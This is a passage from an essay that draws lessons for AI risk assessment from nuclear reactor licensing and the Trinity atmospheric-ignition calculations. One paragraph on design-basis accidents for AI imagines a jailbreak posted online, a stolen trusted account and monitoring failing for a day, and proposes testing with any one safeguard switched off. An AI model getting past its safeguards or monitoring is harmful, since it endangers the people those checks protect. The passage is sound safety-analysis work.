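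Concentrating scarce experts on unfamiliar designs is sensible, but conventional reactors can also have serious accidents. The one at Three Mile Island began with ordinary equipment failures. Licence renewals also raise the question of how reactors age, which start-up tests can't show. The reform's effect on safety will depend on who decides which issues are important enough to send to the committee, and whether the committee can ask to review an issue the NRC has not sent.

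The NRC is also changing its licensing procedure and the evidence it accepts. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosens the rules for licensing hearings. In July, the NRC proposed a much broader, 553-page overhaul (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). Under a rule from October, companies can support an application with test data from reactors that the Energy or War Department has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences from the tested reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. AI developers could adopt a similar requirement when they use evidence from an older model to support the release of a new one.

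### Trinity: a test with no smaller stage

On 16 July 1945, scientists from Los Alamos exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. During the project, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that such a bomb could start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen, which might then spread through the whole atmosphere. The scientists had to settle the matter by calculation, because a smaller explosion would not have produced the temperatures in question, and one that did could have ignited the atmosphere.

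The burning could spread only if fusion heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost energy. According to Physics Today, Hans Bethe estimated before the test that neither the temperature nor the pressure would be high enough. But nobody had measured how readily the nuclei would fuse, so he could not use experimental data to rule out the burning spreading.

In a written report the year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that energy losses were always greater than energy gains. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but none of the bombs then under consideration could produce those temperatures, and even if one did, a further effect would drain energy from the air. The three still wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

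Their approach was sound, since a pessimistic limit on the reaction can settle the question without a precise estimate. But the whole world was at stake, and most of the remaining risk was that the argument itself was wrong. The people who checked it belonged to the same secret project, and nobody outside it could look for mistakes.

Later stories make the decision sound more reckless or dramatic than the documents do. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) repeats the novelist Pearl Buck's account that the physicist Arthur Compton wanted to stop work if there was even the slightest chance of disaster. It also wrongly dates the written report to six months before the test. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled this as a joke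 to relieve tension and said that Konopinski's work had settled the question. Bethe was speaking more than 40 years later, so his memory is weaker evidence than the report for what the scientists had calculated and when.

### What AI developers can borrow

AI developers could adopt the idea of a design-basis accident without estimating any probabilities. A developer could assume that someone posts a working jailbreak online, that a thief takes over a trusted account, or that monitoring fails for a day, and then show that none of these would lead to severe harm. It could also apply the single-failure criterion by showing that the system stays safe with any one safeguard switched off.

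Event trees would also help, even if the probabilities assigned to them are uncertain. Lewis and colleagues trusted the reactor study's ranking of accidents more than its absolute probabilities, and they recommended drawing the trees even where data were scarce. For an AI system, a tree could show which safeguards might fail together.

The numbers used in reactor licensing are much harder to transfer to AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI system. Most current AI risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a structured search for hazards, but AI systems adapt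 to new settings and are hard to inspect. According to Jackson and colleagues, the method produces broad bands of risk instead of probabilities based on past failures.

A reactor also contains a known amount of radioactive material, so the AEC could estimate the worst case in 1957, long before anyone could credibly say how likely it was. A frontier model has no equivalent limit on the harm it could do.

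The biggest obstacle is that there is no agreed list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Lewis's group could list eight kinds of event that might disable several reactor systems at once, including fires, floods, earthquakes and human error. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus in a workshop of 22 experts even on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Any list would also go out of date as models gained new abilities, whereas the lesson of Browns Ferry applied to reactors that would run for decades.
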